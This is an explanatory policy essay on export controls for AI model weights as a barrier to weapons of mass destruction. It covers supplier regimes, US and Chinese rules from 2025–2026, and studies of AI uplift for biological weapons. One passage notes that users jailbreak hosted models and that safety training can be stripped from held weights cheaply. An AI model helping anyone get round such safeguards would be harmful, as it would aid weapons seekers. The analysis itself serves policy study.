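# Export Controls on AI Model Weights as a Barrier to Weapons of Mass Destruction

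## Model weights and the logic of denying weapons technology

Export controls on AI model weights require a company to obtain a government license before it sends the numerical parameters of a trained AI model abroad or shares them with foreign persons. These controls extend an older practice to AI. Since the 1970s, the governments of countries that supply nuclear technology have licensed its export to keep it out of weapons, and they later did the same for chemical, biological and missile technology. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set out a license requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Its grounds included an intelligence assessment that AI could make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, as well as the goal of keeping American leadership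 in AI.

The weapons argument for controlling model weights is worth considering separately. It starts from what a weight file is and how export controls have kept other weapons technology away from people who wanted it.

### What it means to hold the weights

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that developers first write the structure of those operations (the architecture) into code, and that the output at that stage is close to meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an algorithm scores the outputs and adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that determine how heavily each operation counts. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the hardest part of a model for an outsider to produce alone.

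Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, takes a large cluster of advanced chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore skips the initial training and can run the model, copy it and train it further without asking the developer.

Most users of an AI model never hold its weights. They have hosted access, which means that they send requests over a network and receive only answers, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can screen requests, block answers and close accounts. These measures can fail, and users "jailbreak" hosted models by finding wording that gets around the restrictions. But according to *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), providers have countermeasures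 on a hosted service that do not work reliably once a user has the weights. A person with the weights can train the safety features away. NTIA cites a cost of under $200 for doing so to one 2023 Meta model, and notes that nobody else is likely to find out unless the person uploads the result.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while the weights of a closed-weight model stay with its developer and the hosts it approves. A developer can open a closed model but cannot close it again, because a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed," according to NTIA. Theft cannot feasibly be reversed either, because the thief can copy the file and send it anywhere at once. The owner still has the original and so may not notice the theft.

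Export controls are harder to enforce on model weights than on machine tools because weights can be copied. A machine tool shipped to the wrong buyer wears out, needs spare parts, and stands in a building that inspectors might visit. Its supplier can also stop servicing it. A government can revoke the license for a weight file, but that doesn't affect existing copies, so the control can do little once the first copy has left.

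### How denial works

Denial means keeping a state, group or person from getting a weapon by withholding something they need for it. Three informal groups of supplier governments maintain the main international lists of things to withhold.

The oldest of the export control regimes covers nuclear technology. India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The next year, seven governments, including the Soviet Union and the United States, began meeting in London. By its own account, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) now has 48 participating governments and keeps two lists. The Trigger List covers material and equipment made especially for nuclear use, and is so called because an export "triggers" a requirement for international inspection in the receiving country. The second list covers dual-use items, which also have ordinary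 industrial uses.

The Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. The third body, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), covers delivery systems. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, seven states announced it in April 1987 and 35 now belong. Its threshold is a missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Under the MTCR guidelines, governments apply "a strong presumption to deny" transfers of the most sensitive items, whatever purpose the buyer gives, and do not authorize exports of the factories that make them.

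Each member government writes these groups' shared guidelines into its own law and decides its own license applications. Generally, an exporter whose product is on the list applies for a license, and officials then ask whether the product suits the buyer's stated use, whether the buyer has diverted goods before, and how well the receiving country polices its own exports. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), they refuse if they judge that the buyer intends the item for a weapons program or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. If one member has refused a sale, another must consult it before licensing essentially the same sale, which stops buyers from shopping around for approval.

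List-based control requires a license for any item that fits a listed description, whoever the buyer is. Its weakness became clear in the early 1990s, after Iraq (identified by the Nuclear Suppliers Group only as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty) had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build listed ones. The group responded with a dual-use list in 1992, and in 2004 it added a "catch-all" for nuclear-related items that no list describes.

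A catch-all is an end-use control that applies because of an item's purpose or recipient, even if the item is on no control list. The Australia Group and the MTCR have equivalent provisions. Typically, an exporter must apply for a license if the government tells it that an item may be meant for a weapons program, and an exporter who already knows this must report it to the government. These controls don't stop an export when neither the government nor the exporter knows about the intended use.

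The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540*, adopted in April 2004, is legally binding on every state, unlike the political commitments that members of supplier groups make. It forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to outlaw such efforts at home. States must also secure sensitive materials and maintain effective export controls, including controls on end users, with penalties for violations. The mandate of the committee that follows up on the resolution runs until 30 November 2032, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

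Resolution 1540 requires states to control "related materials", which include technology only if international arrangements or national control lists already cover it. On a plain reading, the resolution therefore does not oblige any state to require a license for exporting frontier model weights. A state that knowingly gave a model to a terrorist group for weapons work would still violate the resolution's ban on supporting such work.

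Denial has a mixed record. It slows weapons programs and makes them more expensive, but it has not stopped every determined state. By the suppliers' own account, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have refused few buyers, and almost all the refusals concerned states with nuclear programs outside international inspection. India, whose test prompted the group's creation, received an exemption in 2008 after it had begun separating its civilian nuclear facilities from the rest and had agreed to international inspection of them.

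The Nuclear Suppliers Group admits items to its dual-use list only if they are "significant" and "controllable," and both criteria are useful for assessing model weights. An item can matter a great deal to a weapons program and still be a poor candidate for control, because too many people already have it or because nobody can detect its transfer.

### From goods to files and advice

Long before AI, nonproliferation officials faced the problem that weapons technology can spread without any goods being shipped. A drawing of a component, or a week with someone who has built one, can be as useful to a weapons program as the component itself. Governments therefore extended their controls to intangible transfers, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) describes as non-physical transfers, for example by email or through the cloud.

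Britain's Export Control Act of 2002 gave ministers the power to control transfers of technology "by any means", and the British guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology* dates that power to May 2004. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers technical data sent electronically, by fax or by telephone, as well as technical assistance such as training, consulting, working knowledge and spoken advice. The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses nearly the same definitions, and in July 2025 it endorsed a new paper on controlling intangible transfers, which appears among its *Good Practices*.

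Countries define the export of technology differently. British controls depend mainly on whether the technology goes to a person or place overseas, not on anyone's nationality. American law also recognizes the "deemed export", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The difference is large for an AI developer with an international staff, because a license requirement on weights can apply to its own engineers.

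Existing rules are still poorly suited to AI models. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that most control lists cover software only if someone has specially designed or modified it for a listed item, and technology only if the listed item requires it. A model trained for one weapons-related task might qualify, but a general-purpose model that can both draft contracts and discuss virology probably would not. Brockmann warns that controlling every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development. A government that wants to require export licenses for frontier weights therefore needs a new list entry that describes the model itself, as the 2025 American rule did. Catch-all controls need no new entry because they already cover the transfer of any AI model destined for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

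The old regimes do not control technology or software that is "in the public domain", which the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) define as anything made available without restrictions on its further spread. Openly published weights seem to fall under that exemption, and the American rule did not cover them either. Intangible transfers are also hard to detect. Files do not pass through customs, and SIPRI notes that enforcement has to rely on audits and digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realize that they are exporters.

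Hosted access also complicates export controls, because the software never moves. SIPRI found that states disagree on whether controls on surveillance software apply when a foreign customer uses a program on a cloud server but never downloads it. The 2025 American rule placed no new restrictions on such use of AI models. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement that covered foreign persons' access to two models from the American developer Anthropic. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls that reading of "export" novel. The department lifted the restrictions within the month (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

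The broader reading is defensible. The supplier groups control technical assistance because an expert can help a weapons program without shipping anything. A hosted model that answers an engineer's questions is more like that expert than like a shipment of equipment.

### Three barriers

A government that fears AI help for weapons can put a barrier at three different points.

- A weight control would stop a weapons seeker by keeping the file from reaching it in the first place, whatever purpose it claims.
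- An end-use control would stop a weapons seeker by obliging the supplier to refuse, or to apply for a license, once the supplier or the government learns who the customer is or what the customer intends.
- A model-level safeguard would let the weapons seeker reach the model and stop it there, because the model refuses, a filter blocks the answer, or the provider notices the pattern of requests and closes the account.

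A government can use all of these measures together, and each partly makes up for weaknesses in the others. For instance, a safeguard on a hosted service is much less useful if the customer can get the same model's weights and remove the safeguard.

### The case for weight controls in five premises

Taken step by step, the case for weight controls as a barrier to weapons of mass destruction needs five premises.

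1. **Frontier models give a weapons seeker help that matters.** The measure is uplift: the increase in the chance of completing a weapons task that comes from using AI rather than other available means. A model that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. Nor does advice help much if the seeker's real obstacle is material, equipment or skilled hands. In 2024 NTIA could write that no model, open or closed, offered uplift on such tasks over what was already on the internet. That finding concerned much weaker models than today's, and it cannot settle the matter now.

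2. **The seeker cannot get comparable help from weights outside the control.** Those include open-weight models and models from countries that do not apply the control. "Comparable" means good enough for the weapons task. A free model can trail the frontier by a wide margin on most tests and still be good enough.

3. **The control keeps the covered weights out of the seeker's hands.** Thieves do not apply for licenses. For that reason the 2025 American rule joined its license requirement to security conditions for weights stored abroad. The control must also make a difference of its own, since developers already guard their weights as valuable property and would refuse most strangers without any law.

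4. **Withholding the weights withholds the help.** A seeker who can put the same questions to the same model through an ordinary account may not need the file. For the premise to hold, hosted access must give much less help than possession does, because safeguards work, or because the dangerous uses require retraining, or because the seeker cannot risk having the provider see its requests.

5. **No cheaper barrier does as much.** Licensing costs developers customers and costs allies access, and it takes up officials' time. If end-use controls or safeguards would prevent as much harm for less, a government should prefer them.

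A mother who takes her son's car keys to keep him away from a party can fail in four ways. The party may be close enough to walk to, a friend may lend him a car, he may find a spare key at home, or his sister may drive him using her own key. The ride from his sister is like hosted access to a model, because he gets there without ever holding a key. Any one of these is enough, so the mother has to block all four. If she does, taking the keys keeps him at home, even if she later learns that phoning the hosts would have done the same with less resentment.

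For a weight control to prevent anything, the first four premises must all hold, and strong evidence for three of them cannot make up for the failure of the other. The fifth bears on whether a government should choose the control over another policy, because even a fully effective control could be the wrong choice.

In practice the premises are true to a degree, and a little arithmetic shows how the degrees combine. Let *p* be the seeker's chance of completing a weapon with the controlled weights in hand. Let *b* be its chance with the best help it can still get under the control, whether from open weights, a hosted account, a library or a hired specialist. Let *h* be the chance that the control holds. For a seeker who would otherwise have obtained the weights, the control lowers the chance of a weapon by

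*h* × (*p* − *b*).

If the first premise fails, *p* is no higher than what the seeker could manage without AI, and the bracket falls to zero. If the second or fourth fails, the bracket also shrinks because *b* rises toward *p*. If the third fails, *h* is close to zero. The expression doesn't include cost, so the fifth premise has no bearing on effectiveness.

Even good evidence of uplift is, on its own, a poor guide to what a weight control would achieve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group has a 2 percent chance of success without AI, 4 percent with the best free model and 5 percent with the controlled weights, and that the control keeps those weights from the group four times in five. The frontier model's uplift is 3 percentage points, but the control lowers the group's chance of success by only 0.8 of a point, because the group can still use the free model and the control sometimes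 fails.

*b* also changes as models outside the control improve, and the gap closes. By then, the control has only delayed the seeker. The delay is the time between when the seeker would have had the capability without the control and when the seeker gets an equivalent despite it.

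## Whether the controls aim at weapons programs or at competition with China

The value of a delay depends on the government's goal. A government that wants its companies to stay a year ahead of a rival's can succeed indefinitely, even if the rival eventually matches every model, because better models keep being developed. For a government that wants to keep a group from making a biological weapon, a year's delay only postpones the threat by a year. The group needs a model that is good enough for the task, and once it has one, it keeps that ability however much better other models become.

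American officials have cited both weapons programs and competition with China as reasons for controlling model weights. These statements are weak evidence of purpose, because officials who draft an export rule have an incentive to list every reason that supports it. The rule's design is better evidence. A control designed to hold back Chinese industry might also keep weights from terrorists, but its drafters would have little reason to close gaps that matter only to terrorists.

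### Five tests of purpose

The two goals call for different rules on at least five points.

| Feature of the control | If the goal is to stop weapons programs | If the goal is to keep a lead over a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A dangerous capability, such as strong results on a test of weapons-related help | General power, such as training compute, size or rank |
| Destinations | Anywhere a weapons seeker might get the weights, friendly countries included | The rival, and places through which it might buy |
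| Legal reason | Nonproliferation, or chemical and biological weapons | Military balance, regional stability or economic security |
| Published weights | Some check before release, since anyone can download them | An exemption, if openness helps the home industry |
| Small specialized biological models | Inside the control | Outside it |

Most of these tests are inconclusive. Training compute, the number of mathematical operations used to train a model, can be a proxy for danger if more capable models are generally more dangerous and nobody has a better measure. A worldwide license requirement can serve either goal, because a rival, like a weapons program, can buy through a friendly country. The legal reason is also weaker evidence than it looks. The American codes for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological controls largely carry out the supplier groups' shared lists, which do not describe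 general-purpose AI models. An official who wanted to control weights quickly might therefore have picked another code whatever the purpose.

Small biological models show the difference between the two aims most clearly. A model trained on biological sequences with modest computing power hardly affects which country leads in AI, but it could matter to a biological weapons program. A government worried mainly about weapons would therefore want to control a model that it could ignore if its main concern were keeping its lead.

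### The stated reasons in January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* dealt mostly with computer chips, but it also added model weights to the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of controlled dual-use items, as entry 4E091. The bureau cited a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which warned of weapons of mass destruction as well as advanced military and intelligence uses, offensive cyber operations, and human rights violations such as mass surveillance. The bureau also cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report, which found that AI might lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction for both states and private groups.

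Weapons of mass destruction are only one of the four dangers on this list, but the bureau drew its most detailed examples from them. It described a model, trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, that helps non-experts troubleshoot their work. It also pointed out that anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers build in against weapons-related requests. To explain why it would normally refuse licenses, it imagined a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and so gains permanent access to everything the model can do.

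The document describes American leadership in AI as a separate national security interest. The bureau concluded that American developers might need to build large computing clusters abroad and store models there to serve foreign customers, and it wanted the controls to allow this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, describes technological leadership as a matter of national security and requires officials to keep reviewing how controls affect it, so even a rule written under it purely to stop weapons would probably mention leadership.

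### What the weights entry covered

The entry applied to closed-weight models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations across all rounds of training. The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance, without claiming that danger begins at this threshold, and promised to consider better measures as they became available. It did not set the threshold lower because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. According to the bureau, government experts also agreed that models above the threshold would make threatening activities significantly easier.

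The threshold could rise, because the entry excluded any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model when a better one was free. But it chose to compare models by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which measure general ability, so a closed model with mediocre general scores and exceptional skill in virology would have fallen outside the control.

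Small biological models fell even further outside it. The technical notes to the entry explain how to count operations for a simple model: each learned number takes part in about six operations for each piece of training data. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* pieces of data therefore takes about

6 × *N* × *D* operations.

Training a hypothetical biological model with 10 billion weights on a trillion pieces of sequence data would take 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The bureau's own example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical or biological data, but the entry had no lower threshold for such models and did not mention the subject of a model's training data.

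The rules on destinations give more support to the weapons reading. The license requirement applied worldwide, and even to models trained abroad if the developer had used chips subject to American controls. An exception allowed exporters to send weights without a license to companies from twelve European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, if the recipient met specified security conditions. Such companies could also hold the weights at sites elsewhere, except in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that group has 22 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

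The bureau would presume denial for other applicants, but its explanation is inconsistent. In one passage, the bureau applied the presumption to "every license application" for these weights, so that officials would scrutinize all of them equally. In a later, more detailed passage, it limited the presumption to destinations outside the favored group and promised a presumption of approval for those inside.

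The choice of favored countries does not closely follow their nonproliferation records. The bureau looked for governments with measures against diversion, which a control aimed at weapons would also require. But it also looked for places whose firms would use AI to bring economic benefits and advance interests shared with the United States. The list left out most of the 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, including Poland and Switzerland. Someone who thinks the controls aim at weapons programs could reply that a good record on nuclear exports does not show that a country's data centers are hard to steal from.

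The bureau also waived the deemed export requirement for anyone employed by a company from the United States or the favored countries. The waiver spared AI developers a great deal of disruption, but it also meant that an employee's nationality or connections, which a weapons control might be expected to account for, did not trigger a license requirement.

The entry's legal reasons for control were regional stability (RS), which applied to every destination, and anti-terrorism (AT), which applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea. The information-security entries in the same rule also carried the AT code. The entry did not include the codes for nuclear nonproliferation (NP), chemical and biological weapons (CB), missile technology (MT) or national security (NS). The bureau had also put its controls on advanced chips under regional stability, so in legal terms it treated model weights as part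 of the same problem as chips.

The bureau exempted published weights, as it generally does with published technology. It gave three further reasons: no open-weight model was then known to have reached 10²⁶ operations, the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and the benefits of open release for research and small companies outweighed the risks "for now." It promised to keep monitoring those risks. Leaving a model uncontrolled once it is public makes sense for either goal. The lack of a check before release is harder to explain if the goal was to stop weapons, because a developer would have needed a license to send a dangerous closed model to one laboratory in Brazil but could have published the same weights for everyone without one.

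The rule's chip provisions limited how much computing power an approved foreign data center company could install in a country, and raised the limits each quarter or so until 2027. The bureau chose the limits to keep these clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. U.S. companies with the broadest authorization had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Moving limits of this kind preserve a lead, but the bureau also defended them on safety grounds, arguing that a staged spread would leave time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections.

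### How the weights entry ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. On 12 May, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. American allies and AI industry leaders had objected that the rule would weaken competitiveness and innovation.

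The official reasons were similar. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials said the rule burdened industry, gave trading partners "second-tier" status and "stifled American innovation." These reasons concern cost and diplomacy, not weapons. They don't include the arguments that models did not help weapons seekers or that a license requirement would not stop thieves. The administration gave up the control because of the fifth premise, which concerns its drawbacks, without taking a position on the other four.

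Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement the bureau issued the same week about companies that supply advanced chips to data centers. Under the statement, if a data center trains AI models for a company from China or another country under arms embargo, the supplier should treat this as a warning sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties to whom exports need a license.

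The entry for model weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. The bureau removed it in November 2026 through an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists entry 4E091 among the provisions deleted when the rule took effect on 19 November. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) also reports the end of the controls on weights and of the country tiers. The bureau kept some parts of the 2025 framework, including its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips, so it chose to drop the control on weights without repealing the whole framework.

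The deletion changed little in practice because the government had never enforced the entry. For the same reason, companies' behavior under the entry cannot show whether a control on weights works. The entry and its deletion are evidence of what American officials once thought worth controlling and what their successors thought they could do without.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

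The main purpose of the new rule was to close a gap in the chip controls. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the bureau advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them from a data center in a country such as Malaysia.

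Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are from Group D:5 countries or Macau, or whose ultimate parent company is. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, The Vanguard USA reports, and linked data centers count as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed if the data center later starts renting them to such customers. Data centers that were already renting chips to them when the rule took effect had 90 days to get a license. Officials review applications case by case.

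The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion likely. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the legal reason is again regional stability.

Computing capacity triggers the remote access rule, and the location of the customer's headquarters determines whether it applies. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the rule, describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around existing chip restrictions through third countries. It refers to threats to national security in general terms and mentions neither model weights nor weapons of mass destruction. Morrison Foerster places the rule in a series of controls, going back to October 2022, that limit Chinese companies'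 access to the computing power they need for frontier AI, with both military and economic competition in mind.

The rule does little about small biological models. At about 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 H100 chips can train the hypothetical model from the earlier example in two or three days. A Chinese customer could rent that many chips without exceeding the rule's limit, and a customer from a country outside Group D:5 faces no such limit.

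The license requirement exempts data centers that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show their users. These programs earn Chinese companies a great deal of money, so an administration that wanted to damage Chinese business in general would have had no reason to spare them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. The target seems to be China's capacity to build and run advanced AI, which has military as well as economic uses.

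WilmerHale also doubts that the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the rule. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress had not passed it. When the bureau announced the rule, it said the rule was written by the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and at their direction, which the firm takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. In the same rule, the administration dropped the weights entry but was willing to take legal and political risks to limit Chinese access to chips.

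### China's proposal of October 2026

Like the United States, China has considered export controls on model weights. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a license. According to the National Law Review (2026), 23 of the additions concern AI, 12 solar technology and five biopharmaceuticals. The ministries took comments until 15 November. The license requirements would apply only once a revised catalogue takes effect, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

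A license would be necessary to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations,
- it has at least two trillion parameters, or
- its capability is at a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten on certain public evaluations at the time of export.

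The 10²⁶ threshold for training compute is the same as in the American rule, and the Ministry of Commerce has said that it consulted international practice. ChinaTalk (2026) found that the threshold would have covered no models at first, because as of 20 October no released Chinese model had reached it. The largest had used about a fifth as much compute. The other two conditions matter more. Many Chinese developers save computing power with designs that use only a fraction of a model's weights for each answer, so training compute understates how capable their models are. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters.

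A place in the top ten is the closest to a pure measure of competition of all the triggers in either country's rules. A model could leave the control without changing, because enough other models had overtaken it. A model that ranked eleventh and was below the two size thresholds would need no license, even if it were unusually helpful for weapons work. The rankings that count include safety performance, so a developer might need a license because its model was among the safest in the world. They also include overall ability, specialized skills, the number of requests a model receives worldwide and training efficiency.

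The other tests give similar results. Registration applies to transfers to anyone outside China, so an American competitor and a buyer in a country with a secret weapons program face the same procedure. Foreigners may still use Chinese models over a network without a license. The draft excludes weights that are already public. A developer that publishes a new model above the thresholds would need a license, but the ministries propose to grant it automatically. Automatic approval would be hard to explain if the ministries feared that terrorists might use the weights. It makes more sense as commercial policy because, as ChinaTalk points out, open release has won Chinese companies trust and users around the world.

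ChinaTalk classes the frontier-model provisions as mainly protecting intellectual property. It adds that in recent years China has used the catalogue mainly for technologies that it dominates and can use as leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing. The registration duty also covers sales of Chinese technology to foreign owners. The government had already forced the reversal of one such deal, the American company Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup that had moved from China to Singapore.

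China's ministries did include controls based on danger in the same draft. It would prohibit the export of specified technology for genetically modifying pathogens and for directed gain-of-function work, which changes what a pathogen can do. The draft's exceptions for other biopharmaceutical deals do not apply to this technology. The draft would also prohibit the export of certain AI technology for producing malicious code. These entries describe a dangerous activity and forbid exporting the means for it, regardless of the model's size or the company's rank, as one would expect of a weapons control. To address the biological danger, the ministries controlled laboratory technology and left model weights to the part of the draft on frontier AI.

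### Three readings of the American record

The best argument for reading the 2025 American entry as a weapons control starts with its worldwide reach. Once weights leave the country they can go anywhere, so a government that feared a terrorist group would want to know about every transfer, even to allies, and would insist on security wherever the weights were stored. The bureau did both. It also left hosted access uncontrolled. That was reasonable if the aim was to stop people from removing safeguards, but it would have been a serious mistake if the aim was to deny rivals the economic benefits of American AI, because a company can get most of those benefits through an ordinary account. On this reading, the bureau used training compute because it was the only measure available in January 2025, and it exempted published weights because of legal practice and because open models were weak at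 the time.

This explains a good deal, but not why the entry left out biological models. The bureau knew of the danger, since it used such a model as its example, and a lower threshold for models trained on biological data would have placed almost no burden on the large AI developers. Later events also weaken the case. If the government had regarded the entry as a barrier to weapons of mass destruction, it would probably have kept a narrower version when it discarded the rest of the framework, or at least explained why the danger had passed.

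Those who think competition motivated the entry can point to its trigger, its legal reason and its place in a rule that was mostly about keeping foreign computing clusters a generation behind. They can also point out that when officials decided the 2025 rule hurt American companies and annoyed allies, they stopped enforcing the weights entry along with everything else. In 2026, officials tightened the controls on China's access to chips and deleted the one on weights. The deletion does not prove that they were indifferent to the risk. The Commerce Department's brief restriction on two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows that it could still act against particular models without a list entry, and the bureau had judged in 2025 that developers held the most advanced closed weights closely anyway. Even so, officials clearly gave controlling weights a lower priority than limiting China's access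 to chips.

A third view is that American officials never had to choose between limiting weapons programs and competing with China, because the same controls might do both. China is the main competitor of the United States in AI, and the US government also questions its compliance with weapons treaties. The official record supports this view to some extent. When the Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022, one of its grounds was that China could use them to improve calculations in the design and testing of weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. The policy statement of May 2025 made the same connection for AI training. Group D:5 also contains Russia, Iran and North Korea, so a rule written with Chinese companies in mind also restricts other governments with weapons programs.

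The goals of impeding weapons programs and competing with China overlap only partly, even when the controls target states. China has had nuclear weapons for decades, so export controls cannot keep it from acquiring them. They can at most make it harder for China to improve its weapons, which serves military competition as much as nonproliferation. The overlap also doesn't explain why published weights are exempt, since every government in Group D:5 can download them.

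The controls' connection to weapons programs is weakest for private groups. On paper, the 2025 entry would have applied to these groups because it required a license or security conditions for transfers to anyone abroad. The rule that replaced it identifies customers by the country where their parent company is headquartered. It doesn't restrict a small group in Europe or Southeast Asia that rents a few hundred chips from a local data center or runs a published model on them.

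## How much AI models add to a biological weapons effort

Controls on model weights can keep a group from making a biological weapon only if the weights would have helped it make one. In 2025, researchers tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. They gave models to half of 153 participants and counted how many people completed the work over eight weeks. The models provided close to zero uplift, but they were older than today's, and a later analysis suggests a different interpretation of the result.

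### Where information is the obstacle

A weapons effort begins with intent and moves through planning, acquisition, production and delivery. A large language model (LLM), the general-purpose system behind chatbots, mostly supplies information, so how much it helps at each stage depends on whether the weapons seeker is held back by a lack of information.

Few people want to carry out a biological attack, and a model does little to change that. David Manheim, who runs a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism. The few who do rarely have the biological expertise or the resources. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI could change this by giving expertise to malicious but otherwise average people. On his argument, a model matters even if it gives no one a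 motive, because it could help more of the people who already have one to act. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project independently.

Information matters most in planning, and models clearly help with it. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, grants that a model can find obscure details and connect ideas across disciplines faster than any literature search. It is less clear how much this adds, since much of the material has been in print for decades. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, counters that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

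**Acquisition** is a smaller obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the American and Soviet biological programs, argues that analysts who borrow the nuclear framework wrongly conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make because most of the technology has civilian uses and is on sale. Buyers do face some barriers, including new US rules on synthetic DNA orders, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* notes. Finding suppliers is partly an information problem, and Olvera thinks AI helps substantially with sourcing.

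If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that equipment is easy to buy and know-how is scarce, governments have more reason to control an AI model that supplies know-how than to control the equipment. But that holds only if a model can supply the right kind of know-how, which she and others doubt.

**Production** is the disputed stage. It involves growing a living organism, keeping it stable and testing it, steps that Olvera describes as physical, manual and different for each organism. **Delivery** is a separate engineering problem, with physical obstacles that advice does not remove. The 2025 trial did not cover delivery.

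Olvera adds an argument from arithmetic. If every step of a plan must succeed, the chance of completing the whole plan is the product of the chances at each step:

*P* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

If a biological weapons effort has seven independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 50 percent chance, the effort has a less than 1 percent chance of success. If a model raised the chance for one step to 90 percent, the overall chance would be only about 1.4 percent. This is a good reason not to assume that an effort will produce a weapon because a model helped with planning.

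The same multiplication can also weaken the conclusion. A model that raised all seven steps from 50 to 70 percent would raise the overall chance of success to about 8 percent, roughly ten times the original figure, though the help at any single step would look modest. Retrying also improves the odds. Three independent attempts at each 50 percent step would bring the overall chance to 39 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, however, because someone who doesn't understand why an experiment failed will probably fail the same way the next time. Advice on what went wrong is therefore more valuable than its share of the plan suggests.

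### The 2025 laboratory trial

In written tests, AI models look like good advisers on failed experiments. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. Novices who worked with models scored 28 percent, which was higher than the experts but far below the models alone.

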